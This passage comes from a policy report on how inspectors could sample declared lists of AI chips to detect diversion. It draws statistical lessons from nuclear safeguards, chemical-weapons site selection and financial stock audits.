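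The few newer counts of actual replacements are closer to the low end. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 second-hand V100s, an older Nvidia chip. Only eight of the 58 incidents required new hardware, and one of those eight was a failed AI chip, which gives a chip replacement rate of 0.8% for the year.

Reports on AI training give much higher failure rates, but most of them count interruptions. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 22 a year per 100 chips. But the recommended remedy for each type of chip error observed was a reset, reboot or restart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or 0.8 per server per year, on a cluster of about 32,000 chips.

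The share of interruptions that lead to a replacement varies widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 23% of failures, and a study of 256 chips in which it resolved 73%. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures required repair by the vendor. Those failures may not all have been in AI chips, but they suggest that a fair amount of equipment is away for repair at some sites.

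### Replacements that nobody has reported

A replacement causes a false alarm only if the list still shows the old chip. The next table gives the chance that 299 checks, the number needed to detect a 1% diversion with 95% probability, include at least one outdated entry. It assumes that owners report every replacement at their next update and make no other errors.

| Chips replaced per year | Time since last update | Entries wrong | Chance of a false alarm |
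|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 1 week | 0.01% | 3% |
| 0.45% | 1 month | 0.04% | 11% |
| 0.45% | 6 months | 0.2% | 49% |
| 5% | 1 week | 0.1% | 25% |
| 5% | 1 month | 0.4% | 71% |
| 5% | 6 months | 2.5% | over 99.9% |

An owner who replaces 5% of chips a year but reports weekly is less likely to cause a false alarm than one who replaces 0.45% a year and last reported six months ago. The six-month reporting interval in the US Data Center VEU program would be too long for a zero-acceptance plan.

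If replacements, moves and typing errors together make 0.5% of entries wrong, 299 checks have a 78% chance of raising an alarm at an honest site. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a list with no more than one wrong entry in 10,000.

The IAEA's zero-acceptance plans allow for measurement error when defining a defect. An item typically fails only if the inspector's measurement differs from the operator's by more than three standard deviations, which rarely happens by chance (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016, *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*). A serial number either matches or doesn't, so chip inspectors need to allow for errors in another way.

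### Tolerating a few defects

One option is to raise an alarm only if the sample contains more than c defects. If a share p of a long list is wrong, the chance that n checks raise no alarm is

A(p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c

Each term is the chance of finding exactly i defects. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots A against p. With a zero-acceptance plan, the curve falls steeply from the start, so even a few wrong entries are likely to cause an alarm. With a larger c, the curve stays close to 100% at first and falls later. A larger sample makes the fall steeper, so the plan better distinguishes careless owners from cheating ones.

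Suppose 0.5% of entries are wrong for innocent reasons and inspectors want to detect an owner who has diverted another 1.5%, for a total of 2%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the diversion. The smallest plan that meets both limits has 523 checks and raises an alarm at the sixth defect. A zero-acceptance plan, which raises an alarm at the first defect, needs only 149 checks for the same chance of missing the diversion, but has a 53% chance of a false alarm.

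| Entries wrong | Chance of an alarm: 149 checks, first defect | Chance of an alarm: 523 checks, sixth defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 53% | 5% |
| 1% | 78% | 42% |
| 2% | 95% | 95% |
| 3% | 99% | 99.8% |

Smaller diversions are much harder to separate from errors. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% with the same error rates takes about 3,100 checks on a long list, with an alarm at the 23rd defect.

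Better record-keeping is probably cheaper than doing so many checks. If innocent errors fall from 0.5% to 0.1%, inspectors can detect the same 1.5% diversion with 295 checks, raising an alarm at the second defect. An owner who replaces 5% of chips a year could get close to 0.1% by reporting weekly, as long as other errors are rare.

### Second samples

Inspectors can also save checks by drawing a second sample only when the first is inconclusive. To distinguish between the same defect rates of 0.5% and 2%, they could start by checking 270 chips. They would accept the list if they found no more than one defect and raise an alarm if they found six or more. If they found two to five, they would check another 400 chips and raise an alarm if the two samples together contained seven or more defects.

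This plan also keeps both error probabilities below 5%. At a site with 0.5% of entries wrong, inspectors would need the second sample about 39% of the time and make about 425 checks on average instead of 523. At a site with 0.1% wrong, they would average about 282 checks.

The first sample's defects must still count after the second draw, or an owner who had diverted chips would get another chance to pass. Inspectors should also set the thresholds in advance and draw the second sample during the same visit, before the owner can bring in missing chips.

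### False alarms over many visits

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one visit can be too high for a whole inspection regime. If each visit to an honest site has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 600 visits will produce about six, and the chance of having none is 0.2%. The 5% rate in the 523-check plan would produce about 30.

Raising the threshold from six defects to nine would reduce the 30 false alarms to about one, but it would also lower the chance of detecting a site with 2% of entries wrong from 95% to 72%. To have about one false alarm in 600 visits and still detect 95% of such sites, inspectors would need to make about 970 checks per visit and raise an alarm at the 13th defect.

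Whether six false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. They could end the agreement if each led to a public accusation against a government, but would be a minor burden if each only meant an extra day of checking.

### Diverting just below the tolerance

An owner can exploit a tolerance by keeping perfect records and diverting about as many chips as the inspectors expect to be missing for innocent reasons. Under the 523-check plan, an owner with no other errors can take 50 chips from a hall of 10,000 and face only a 5% chance of an alarm. Across 100 halls, that would be 5,000 chips. The inspectors would see the same results from an honest owner with careless staff.

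Inspectors can make this harder by asking for an explanation of every defect, including those below the alarm threshold. They should also base the tolerance on error rates across many owners, because an owner judged against its own history could get a larger tolerance by keeping bad records for a few years.

Inspectors can also pool results over sites and years. Suppose innocent errors affect 0.5% of entries and an owner diverts another 0.25% of the chips at every site. One visit with 523 checks has only a 20% chance of raising an alarm. Over 20 visits, inspectors would make 10,460 checks and expect about 52 defects from an honest owner and 78 from this one. If they raised an alarm at 71 or more total defects, they would have about an 81% chance of detecting the diversion and less than a 1% chance of a false alarm for an honest owner.

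Nuclear inspectors pool their measurements for the same reason. In addition to testing items one at a time, the IAEA calculates a difference statistic for the whole stratum:

D = N × (average of O − I)

where N is the number of items in the stratum, O is the operator's declared value for a sampled item and I is the inspector's measurement of it. D estimates how much material is missing in total. Suppose an operator has removed 2% of the material from every container, and an inspector measures 100 containers with a random error of 5% each. If only differences above 15% count, the item tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one alarm, compared with 13% if nothing is missing. The random error of the average is only 0.5%, so a threshold of three standard deviations is 1.5%. A test of the average has an 84% chance of detecting the removal and almost no chance of a false alarm.

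*The effectiveness of sampling plans*, a study of nuclear inspections that combine the two tests, explains that the stratum statistic is better at detecting small biases. Item tests remain useful for finding large shortages in a few containers, which might barely affect the average.

Burr and colleagues show that taking more measurements doesn't reduce errors that all the measurements share, so pooling can't remove them. If the inspector's instrument in the example also had an unknown bias of around 1%, the threshold would have to rise to about 3.4%, and the chance of detection would fall to 11%. For chips, the equivalent is a wrong estimate of the innocent error rate. If honest owners really had 0.75% of entries wrong instead of 0.5%, the pooled test above would wrongly flag each of them 81% of the time.

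Inspectors therefore need good data on innocent errors before they rely on pooled results. In simulations by Burr and colleagues, planners who had only four earlier measurements typically misjudged the sample size they needed by about 13 items. With 15 earlier measurements, the error fell to eight items. A chip inspectorate could spend its first year measuring error rates at sites it has little reason to suspect. Pooling results also takes years, so it can't replace a test at each visit when a diversion could cause harm within months.

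### From discrepancy to finding

Inspectors can avoid many false alarms by giving the owner a chance to explain a discrepancy before it counts as a defect. The next table gives one possible procedure. Its deadlines are illustrative, chosen to fit the earlier estimates that moving 500 chips between distant sites takes 20 hours and a forbidden training run takes 90 days.

| Step | What happens | Deadline |
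|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy | Inspectors photograph the slot, record the missing serial number and freeze movements at the site | Immediately |
| Explanation | The owner produces a repair ticket, transfer notice or return receipt from before the visit | 4 hours |
| Recount | A second inspector rereads the label, searches the hall's servers for the missing number and retests chips that didn't respond | Same day, or the next day for a faulty chip |
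| Wider sample | Inspectors check more chips at the site and, if more are missing, at the owner's other sites | Begins within 12 hours and ends within a week |
| Formal finding | The inspectorate decides whether the discrepancy is explained, unexplained or evidence of diversion | 30 days |

The owner's documents must date from before the inspectors named the site, because otherwise staff could write a repair ticket for each missing chip during the visit. Inspectors can ask the manufacturer whether a returned chip arrived, and they can require owners to keep failed chips until someone has checked them. CNAS's proposal would require owners to tell a central registry when they resell, destroy or lose a chip, which would give inspectors another record to compare. If an owner misses a deadline, the discrepancy should count as unexplained.

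Good documentation would make a zero-acceptance plan much more practical. If 0.5% of entries are wrong, 299 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one error. If owners can quickly explain 90% of the errors, the chance of finding an unexplained one falls to 14%. If they can explain 99%, it falls to 1.5%.

But an owner who plans a diversion can also prepare false documents, so inspectors should keep a count of the discrepancies they have accepted as explained. An owner who diverted 500 chips from a hall of 10,000 and reported them as failures would report a replacement rate at least ten times that of the supercomputing center. At a site where 5% of chips actually failed each year, the false reports would double the reported rate. Large operators probably have the data for such comparisons. Meta, for example, tracks hardware swaps separately from training failures, according to *Architecting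 for Hardware Diversity* (2026).

How severely to respond at each step is a separate choice. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a follow-up investigation when there is reason to suspect a violation, and enforcement once investigators confirm it. CNAS would let BIS act sooner. If an owner did not send in a chip, or the chip failed inspection, BIS could investigate the current and previous owners, check the owner's facilities, or issue a temporary denial order if the owner might be planning to buy more controlled chips. The order could stop a smuggler from getting more chips during the investigation, but it could also cut off an honest company because of one lost repair ticket. BIS could reduce that risk by waiting for the wider sample, which would delay the order by about a week under the deadlines above.

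## What nuclear and chemical weapons inspections show

Two international inspectorates already sample from declared lists. The IAEA checks nuclear material item by item, often with several instruments of different accuracy. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, picks a small number of industrial sites each year from a list of thousands. Chip inspectors would have to choose which sites to visit and then decide how closely to check the chips there.

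### How the IAEA plans its checks

The operator of a nuclear plant declares every item it holds, such as a cylinder of uranium or a bundle of reactor fuel. Inspectors sort the items into strata and set a goal quantity (such as 8 kg of plutonium) and a detection probability for each stratum. They then divide the sample among up to three methods. They use the quickest method on many items, though it detects only large shortages, and the most accurate method on only a few.

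Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, give the formula for how well each method works. Let δ be the instrument's typical error as a share of the declared amount, and s the share of an item's contents that is missing. With the usual alarm threshold of three standard deviations, or 3δ, the chance q that inspectors notice the shortage is

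q = 1 − Φ((3δ − s) / ((1 − s)δ))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. With a 5% error, q is 13% if a tenth of the material is missing, 50% if 15% is missing and 89% if a fifth is missing. In the chip calculations, q was a fixed property of the check. Here it also depends on how much the operator took from each item.

The operator may have emptied a few items or taken a little from many. Inspectors therefore calculate the detection probability for each possible number of defective items and plan for the lowest one. After the visit, they use the same calculation to assess the detection probability they achieved.

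### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear inspectors distinguish three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all of an item's content is missing. In a partial defect, a substantial fraction is missing. In a bias defect, only a small amount is missing, usually from each of many items. These terms usually have no exact boundaries, but Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, quantify them using three instruments for checking used reactor fuel under water.

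Used fuel gives off a faint glow. With a simple viewing device, an experienced inspector needs three seconds to confirm that an object is used fuel, but would notice a defect only if all the fuel pins in the bundle were gone. A digital camera takes one or two minutes and reveals the loss of 30% or more of the pins. A gamma-ray scanner can reveal a single missing pin, but takes seven minutes, including the time to move the bundle into it.

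The paper's main example is a pond with 2,500 fuel bundles, each containing 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. The table applies the paper's formula to an inspection plan with 10 checks by viewer, 65 by camera and 25 by scanner. In every row, the operator takes 8 kg of plutonium.

| Pins taken from each bundle | Bundles affected | Instruments that reveal it | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
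| 2 | 192 | Scanner | 87% |
| 28 | 14 | Scanner | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | Scanner, camera | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | Scanner, camera | 17% |
| All 96 | 4 | All three | 15% |

The operator does best by taking 28 pins from each bundle, one fewer than the camera would reveal. To raise the lowest detection probability to 90%, inspectors would need 172 checks by viewer, 543 by camera and 379 by scanner. These would take about 53 hours of measurement, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. A 50% target would take 17 hours. The IAEA asks for a high detection probability before fuel goes into storage casks, because inspectors can't easily check it again afterwards. Chip inspectors could likewise do their most careful check just before they seal a hall.

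As with label checks and attestation, checking everything with the weaker method cannot replace using the accurate one. In a second pond with 2,000 bundles, inspectors who used the scanner on 20 and the viewer on the rest would have only about a 3% chance of detecting the diversion that is hardest to find.

An official detection target can also leave room for a diversion just below it. STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, described IAEA criteria that required a partial-defect test of used fuel to detect the removal of half the pins. An operator who knew that inspectors tested only to this standard would remove slightly less than half.

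### The same defects in a chip hall

| Defect | Nuclear example | Nearest equivalent for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | A bundle with no fuel left in it | A missing chip, or a dummy in its slot |
| Partial | A bundle with 28 of 96 pins missing | A server with three of its eight chips missing, or a weaker model in place of the declared one |
| Bias | One pin missing from each of 384 bundles | A list that overstates the number of chips by a fraction of a percent, or a slightly slower version of the declared chip in every slot |

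The category of gross defects applies directly to data centers. Missing chips are partial defects only if inspectors treat the server as the item. If they sample individual chips, each one is either present or missing, and the owner gains nothing by taking one chip from each of 100 servers instead of emptying 13. In either case, if 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, inspectors need to check 227 for a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

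Those 227 chips, however, would be in about 210 servers. If opening servers takes most of the time, inspectors may prefer to draw servers and check all eight chips in each. The number of chips the owner takes from each server then matters again. If inspectors count the servers, the owner would leave at least one chip in each. The owner could still take all the chips from only 15 servers, with seven from each of 14 and two from the last, so inspectors would have to open 177 of the 1,250 servers for the same 90% chance.

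A quick test of medium accuracy would help, as the camera does in the fuel pond. Inspectors might measure a server's power use while it runs a set task. If this test could detect four or more missing chips, they could open 81 servers and run the power test on another 96. They would still have to check 648 chips in the opened servers, so the plan saves time only if the remaining chips in a server can be attested quickly after the first. Dummy chips that drew power would defeat the test. Krieger and colleagues leave out a similar trick, replacing fuel pins with dummies that give off nearly the same signal.

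Bias defects are a much smaller problem for chips, because inspectors can count chips exactly. In the model fuel plants that Reardon and colleagues studied, the goal quantity was 2,500 kg of uranium. At a plant that processed 600 tons a year, the total balance had a standard deviation of about 1,800 kg from measurement error, so a loss of 2,500 kg could easily be mistaken for it. A list of 10,000 chips has no such uncertainty. Each serial number also identifies the chip's model, so it should expose a slower version if the identification is genuine.

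In chip inspections, the closest equivalent to measurement error is bookkeeping error. An owner can hide a diversion by keeping it smaller than the tolerance for innocent mistakes, as the 523-check plan showed. Instrument error would return if an agreement limited measured computing power instead of the number of chips of each model. An owner could then report every hall as 1% faster than it was, and inspectors would need a speed test accurate enough to detect the difference.

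### Simulating inspections

The IAEA's calculations usually assume that a diverter takes the same amount from each affected item and that instrument errors follow a normal distribution. In *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), Gazze, Aghara and colleagues tested these assumptions by simulating inspections with typical IAEA data. They varied the amount diverted from zero to twice the goal quantity. The steps were 1% of the goal for loose material and, for solid items, the smallest piece someone could realistically remove, such as a fuel pin or plate.

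*Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, explains how this kind of model runs. In each trial, the computer draws a random sample and calculates the chance that the instruments detect a defect in it. The average of these chances over many trials is the detection probability. The program runs 2,000 trials at a time and stops when the standard error falls to 0.2 percentage points.

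Gazze and colleagues first confirmed that their model agreed with the IAEA's formulas. When they dropped the equal-amounts assumption, they found "significant complexity" in how well partial-defect measurements work. Planners can treat this as a caution, but it gives them little basis for correcting their plans. In the one unequal diversion that Krieger and colleagues worked through, an operator who took four pins from each of 21 bundles and 30 from each of ten others would face at least an 85% chance of detection under a plan designed for 50%. Their paper leaves open whether equal amounts are always the diverter's best choice.

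The simulation team also took measurements with a hand-held radiation detector while removing plates from research-reactor fuel, and used the detector's observed performance in the model instead of the usual normal curve. Chip inspectors could do the same. A supplier could prepare servers with a known number of fake chips, and inspectors who didn't know which chips were fake could try to find them. This would replace the guessed values of q with measured ones, although small trials leave a wide margin of error. If inspectors found 45 of 50 fakes, the true detection rate could be from about 78% to 97%. The result would also apply only to fakes as good as the supplier's.

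### Unequal items and mixed chip fleets

The manual's rule that a diverter gains nothing by splitting the goal quantity between strata is only approximately true. Bevill and colleagues give an example of a uranium enrichment plant with three strata, where inspectors measure 137 of 1,800 cylinders. The numbers are invented but representative of real calculations. An operator who takes the whole goal quantity from one stratum faces a detection probability of at least 13.2%. He can lower it to 11.2% by taking 80% of the goal quantity from the enriched uranium and 20% from the depleted uranium.

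The operator gains from splitting the diversion across strata because he can only tamper with a whole number of cylinders. The goal is 75 kg of uranium-235 and an enriched cylinder holds 60 kg, so he must tamper with at least two cylinders to take the full goal from that stratum, but only one to take 80% of it. In a plutonium example with four strata, a plan with at least a 90.8% detection probability in each stratum had only an 84.6% probability of detecting the operator's best split.

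Items within a stratum can also hold different amounts of material. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines the IAEA's assumption that every item holds the stratum's average amount. In the paper's model, the contents vary at random and the operator empties as few items as possible to reach the goal amount. The number of emptied items is therefore uncertain, as are the sample size inspectors need and the detection probability they achieve.

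Differences between chips can be much larger than random variation between containers. Suppose a hall has 9,500 old chips and 500 new ones that are each ten times as powerful, and inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 1% of the total computing power. If they assume every chip has average power, they expect such a loss to involve 100 missing chips, so they check 296 chips from across the whole list. But the owner can remove 1% of the computing power by taking 15 new chips, and 296 checks have only a 36% chance of detecting that any of them are missing.

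As with the earlier mixed list, sampling the two models separately solves most of the problem, with 90 checks of the new chips and 193 of the old. Rounding still gives the owner a small advantage. If he takes 14 new chips and five old ones, the detection probability is 94.6% instead of 95%. Krieger and colleagues found a similar gap in a pond with two classes of fuel. Plans designed for a 90% detection probability in each class gave 88.1% for one split of the diversion between the classes. Seven more measurements in each class raised the probability above 90% for all the splits they had first tested.

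Inspectors who stratify a mixed fleet by model should therefore also use a computer to calculate the worst split and add a few checks to cover it. Grouping chips by age or building would put strong and weak models in the same stratum. A small batch of the newest chips may be the most important stratum in the hall, even though it barely affects the average.

### How the OPCW chooses chemical plants

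Many ordinary chemical plants could make ingredients for weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention's broadest category, "other chemical production facilities", covers sites that make organic chemicals outside its special lists, and the OPCW has to select these sites at random. *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015) puts the number open to inspection at 4,278. That year's budget allowed 241 industrial inspections, including 169 of these sites, or about 4% of those open to inspection.

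The budget for 2020 was also 169 inspections, but COVID-19 affected the number carried out (OPCW, 2021). The OPCW selected 162 sites for 2021 (OPCW, 2022) and 110 for 2022 (OPCW, 2023). If the list is still about as long as it was in 2015, 110 sites are 2.6% of it.

When these inspections began in 2000, the OPCW first drew a country, with equal chances for each, and then a site within it. A plant in a country with few sites was therefore far more likely to receive a visit than one in a country with hundreds. Since 2008, a single draw has taken account of both the number of sites in a country and what they make. OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) describes the version introduced in 2012, which gives each site a relevance score:

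A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

N is the number of relevant plants at the site. M is 3 for sites that produce between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 for all other sites. G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product. P is 7 if any plant makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise. A is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if the site has not been inspected in the past ten years.

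A small single plant with an ordinary product scores 1, while a medium-sized site with four plants, a product in the top group, some phosphorus chemistry and no earlier inspection scores 1,176.

The OPCW then splits each country's uninspected sites into thirds by score and combines the thirds from all countries into three pools. It makes 85% of first inspections in the top pool, 10% in the middle one and 5% in the bottom one. Because the pools are about the same size, a site in the top pool is on average 17 times as likely to be selected as one in the bottom pool. The OPCW inspects the few low-scoring sites for deterrence. A fourth pool, made up of sites already inspected, received 5% of inspections until 2011 and 20% in 2015.

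Within each pool, countries with more sites get more inspections, but not proportionally more. Half of a country's weight comes from one plus half the square root of its number of sites, and the other half from the same formula applied to its total score. On the first measure, a country with four sites gets 2 points and a country with 400 gets 11, so each site in the country with four has about 18 times the weight.

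The treaty also limits inspections per country, which further reduces a site's chance of being inspected in large countries. A country's yearly limit is three inspections plus 5% of the number of its declared sites, or 20 if that is lower. Inspections of a smaller class of listed chemical plants count toward this limit. A country with 1,000 sites knows that inspectors will skip at least 980 of them that year. OPCW (2017) acknowledges that some countries reached their limits, and that the inspections they would have received went to others.

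The method also relies on what states declare. The OPCW warns that a late declaration can leave a site out of the draw and that an inaccurate one can send inspectors to an irrelevant plant. A state that failed to mention a plant's phosphorus chemistry would cut the site's score by a factor of seven. The treaty also lets member states propose where to inspect, but they have not agreed how to include these proposals in the draw, so the method is officially still temporary.

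### Using the OPCW's method for chips

A 4% yearly chance of a visit is a weak deterrent. Under the earlier formula, even if inspectors caught every violation at the sites they visited, the penalty would have to be more than 24 times the gain to deter cheating. The OPCW's coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many chip sites inspectors should visit, although its method of selecting sites has useful features.

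According to Gulay and Forman, before the OPCW selects sites to inspect, staff check the declared data, run trial selections and correct mistakes. They then freeze the data, and the Director-General runs the program that makes the official selection. A chip inspectorate could follow the same steps with its list of sites, provided that staff logged every correction so that nobody could quietly adjust the data to protect a favored site. A score based on the number of chips of each model could serve as the published selection rule suggested earlier, and separate pools could reserve some visits for low-risk sites.

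The country limits would be harder to justify. In the earlier example with ten chips missing at each of 300 sites, inspectors needed 34 visits for a 90% chance of detection. If all 3,000 sites were in one country, a limit of 20 visits would lower that chance to 74%. The square-root rule would also favor a state that spread its chips over many small data centers. An agreement could still guarantee each state a minimum number of visits for fairness. Under its guidelines, for example, the OPCW aims to inspect industrial sites in at least half of the countries with eligible sites each year, and to let no more than about eight years pass between inspections in any country.

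The OPCW gives lower priority to chemical plants it has already inspected, which lets it reach new ones sooner. Chip inspectors should not copy this practice. Chips, unlike chemical plants, are easy to move, so inspectors need the surprise repeat visits described earlier.

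## What financial auditors learned from counting stock

Nuclear material and chemical plants are hard to move unnoticed. Financial auditors have more experience with goods that fit in a truck. Their usual worry is similar to diversion, because a company that wants to look richer than it is may list stock it doesn't have.

### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

At the end of 1937, the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug wholesaler, showed $44 million of stock. About $10 million of this did not exist, as the American Institute of Accountants (1939) reported in a confidential summary of the official hearings. The fictitious stock was supposedly crude drugs that five Canadian suppliers were storing for the company.

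The auditors had spent 21,000 hours on that year's accounts. They compared stock sheets with the company's records and checked prices against invoices and trade journals. They also received letters at their own offices in which the five suppliers confirmed how much stock they held. But the suppliers were dummy companies, and the letters and invoices appear to have been forged. The president, the assistant treasurer and the head of the stock department were allegedly brothers using assumed names, with a fourth brother helping from outside the company.

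Nothing in the summary suggests that an auditor ever went to look at the drugs. Price Waterhouse agreed not to examine the stock physically when it took on the audit in 1924, according to Baxter's *McKesson & Robbins* (1999). *Audit of Inventories* (1986), a joint study by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants, explains that auditors before 1939 usually examined only records, arguing that they weren't qualified to identify their clients' many kinds of goods.

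The McKesson documents were consistent with one another because the same people had produced them all. Chip inspectors who look for contradictions in an owner's documents before a visit could be fooled in the same way.

The profession changed its rules within a year. The new procedure, reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), required auditors to attend the stock count wherever this was "practicable and reasonable" and allowed them to ask for physical tests. For goods held by an outside warehouse, a letter from the warehouse was still enough, unless the goods were a significant share of the company's assets, in which case the auditor had to make further inquiries. McKesson's auditors had collected such letters, so the further inquiries are the part of the rule that might have exposed the fraud.

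### Current duties

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Under its standard *AS 2510*, an auditor who has not become satisfied about the stock by observing the company's own counts cannot rely on testing the records alone. The auditor must always make or observe some physical counts, and also test the transactions between the count and the date of the accounts. The PCAOB is considering changes to this standard, which contains some of the board's oldest requirements.

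Most other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISA), which likewise require auditors to attend the stock count if the stock is material and attendance is practicable. The current British edition of the standard on stock is the FRC's *ISA (UK) 501* (2025).

PCAOB's separate sampling standard, *AS 2315*, gives the example of an auditor who is testing whether staff follow a procedure and will tolerate a failure rate of up to 5%. If 60 sampled items contain no failures, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is probably acceptable, but two failures may be too many. This fits the logarithmic formula, which requires 59 checks for a 5% defect rate and 95% confidence. A 5% tolerance would be very loose for chips. It amounts to 500 chips in a hall of 10,000, and 60 checks would have only a 45% chance of detecting a 1% diversion.

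The international sampling standard limits the excuses an auditor can accept. Under FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated May 2022)* (2022), an item that the auditor cannot check by the planned method or a suitable alternative counts as an error. An auditor may treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare" circumstances, after extra work that makes it highly certain that the rest of the list is unaffected. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may extend the check to every item with that feature. Similarly, a chip inspector who found two chips missing from the same delivery could check every chip in that delivery.

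Both standards also permit haphazard selection, which chip inspectors should avoid for the reasons given earlier.

### Counting in both directions

During a count, auditors select items from the company's list and look for them on the floor, which reveals missing goods. They also select items on the floor and look for them on the list, which reveals goods the company has left out. Similarly, the PCAOB sampling standard suggests looking for unrecorded sales by sampling shipping documents instead of sales records.

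Suppose an owner under a cap on computing power lists 10,000 chips but has 10,200 in the hall. If inspectors pick chips from the list and look for them in the hall, every check will pass. If they instead pick occupied chip positions at random and look up the serial numbers on the list, about 150 checks give them a 95% chance of finding an unlisted chip.

The AICPA and Canadian study describes how companies keep a count orderly. They work in teams of two, pairing someone who knows the goods with someone who does not normally have access to them. Each lot gets a numbered tag in two copies. One copy stays with the goods and the other goes to the supervisor, who can use the numbers to spot missing tags. Chips already have serial numbers, but numbered tags on racks would help inspectors avoid skipping a row or counting it twice.

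Some of the study's advice depends on trusting the company. For a count that runs day and night for three days, the study suggests the auditor might attend one shift a day and ask about the rest. At a data center, an owner could use the unattended shifts to move servers into halls the inspectors had not yet checked.

### Deliveries, dates and outside warehouses

Ideally, no goods move during a stock count, for the same reason that arms inspectors ask for a freeze. If deliveries must continue, the company needs a cut-off, a fixed moment that determines which goods belong in the count. Suppose 400 chips leave one data center on 30 June and reach another on 2 July, and both sites file lists dated 1 July. If both lists include the chips, the owner appears to have 400 more than it does, and if neither list includes them, the records omit them. Using one cut-off time for all sites and listing chips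 in transit separately avoids both errors.

The transit list is also an obvious place to hide a shortage. An owner missing 400 chips could claim they were on a truck. Inspectors would then need to see the shipping papers from before the visit and, preferably, be at the destination when the truck arrived.

Inspectors will often check a list that is several days old. If the list for 1 October shows 10,000 chips and inspectors count 9,960 on 10 October, the two figures agree if 60 chips left in between and 20 arrived. Auditors make the same adjustment when a count doesn't fall on the date of the accounts, but the adjustment is only as reliable as the delivery records. Inspectors could confirm the larger movements with the companies that sent or received the chips, after checking that those companies exist.

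Good continuous records make surprise visits easier. The 1939 rule let auditors attend a count on any date they chose if the company kept its stock records up to date and regularly compared them with the goods. A data center with a live equipment database does not need a fixed annual count in practice, so inspectors could choose the date without telling the owner.

Chips often sit in a building that their owner does not own. Under the PCAOB standard, an auditor checking goods in an outside warehouse starts by getting written confirmation from the warehouse. If the goods are a significant share of the owner's assets, the auditor should take at least one more step, such as testing how the owner vets the warehouse, obtaining an independent accountant's report on the warehouse's controls, or observing a count there. If the owner has borrowed against the goods, the auditor may also ask the lender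 to confirm the details. Asking lenders could help chip inspectors too, because lenders have their own reasons to know where their collateral is.

### Sampling by value

Auditors usually care more about a $50,000 item than a $50 one. In monetary-unit sampling, they treat each dollar on the list as a separate unit, draw dollars at random and check the items that contain them. In each draw, a $50,000 item is then a thousand times as likely to be selected as a $50 one. The FRC standard notes that this directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the sample size.

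Chip inspectors could draw units of computing power instead of dollars. The table shows a list of six chips with 25 units in total.

| Chip | Units of computing power | Numbers assigned |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 3 to 12 |
| D | 1 | 13 |
| E | 10 | 14 to 23 |
| F | 2 | 24 and 25 |

The inspectors draw a random number from 1 to 25. If it is 9, they check chip C. Each draw has a 40% chance of selecting C and a 4% chance of selecting A.

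The method works well for the earlier hall with 9,500 old chips and 500 new ones that are each ten times as powerful. The hall has 14,500 units of computing power, so a 1% loss is 145 units. Each draw has a 1% chance of landing on a missing unit, whether the owner has taken 145 old chips or 14 new ones and five old ones, so 299 draws give a 95% chance of detection in either case. Some draws land on the same chip, so the inspectors check about 287 different chips, 93 new and 194 old. That is close to the 283 checks needed with separate samples for each model, but the owner no longer gains from taking a mix of old and new chips.

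As with selecting sites by size, however, the weights come from the owner's list. If the owner listed 15 of the new chips as old ones, each would have a tenth of its proper chance of selection, and 299 draws would have only about a 27% chance of including any of them. Monetary-unit sampling is therefore poor at finding understated holdings, though it is good at finding overstated ones. Under a computing cap, inspectors would still need the test from floor to list.

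The PCAOB standard also advises auditors to examine every item large enough to contain an intolerable error by itself, rather than sampling those items. Applied to whole sites, this would mean visiting every site large enough to hide the goal quantity. In the earlier example with 11 sites and 1,000 diverted chips, that would be all 11, although the inspectors could make only three visits.

### Phar-Mor and the salad oil fraud

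Auditors kept missing stock frauds after 1939. The Journal of Accountancy article *Ghost Goods* (2001) names several, including those at Phar-Mor and in the salad oil trade. These cases show how a count can fail but not how often, because nobody knows how many frauds auditors have missed or deterred.

*Inventory Fraud* reports that the auditors of Phar-Mor, a chain of 300 American discount drugstores, failed to notice inflated inventory for several years. The company sought bankruptcy protection in 1992. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* reports that inflated inventory and other manipulation had overstated earnings by $985 million in three years, and that a federal jury found the auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, liable to a group of investors.

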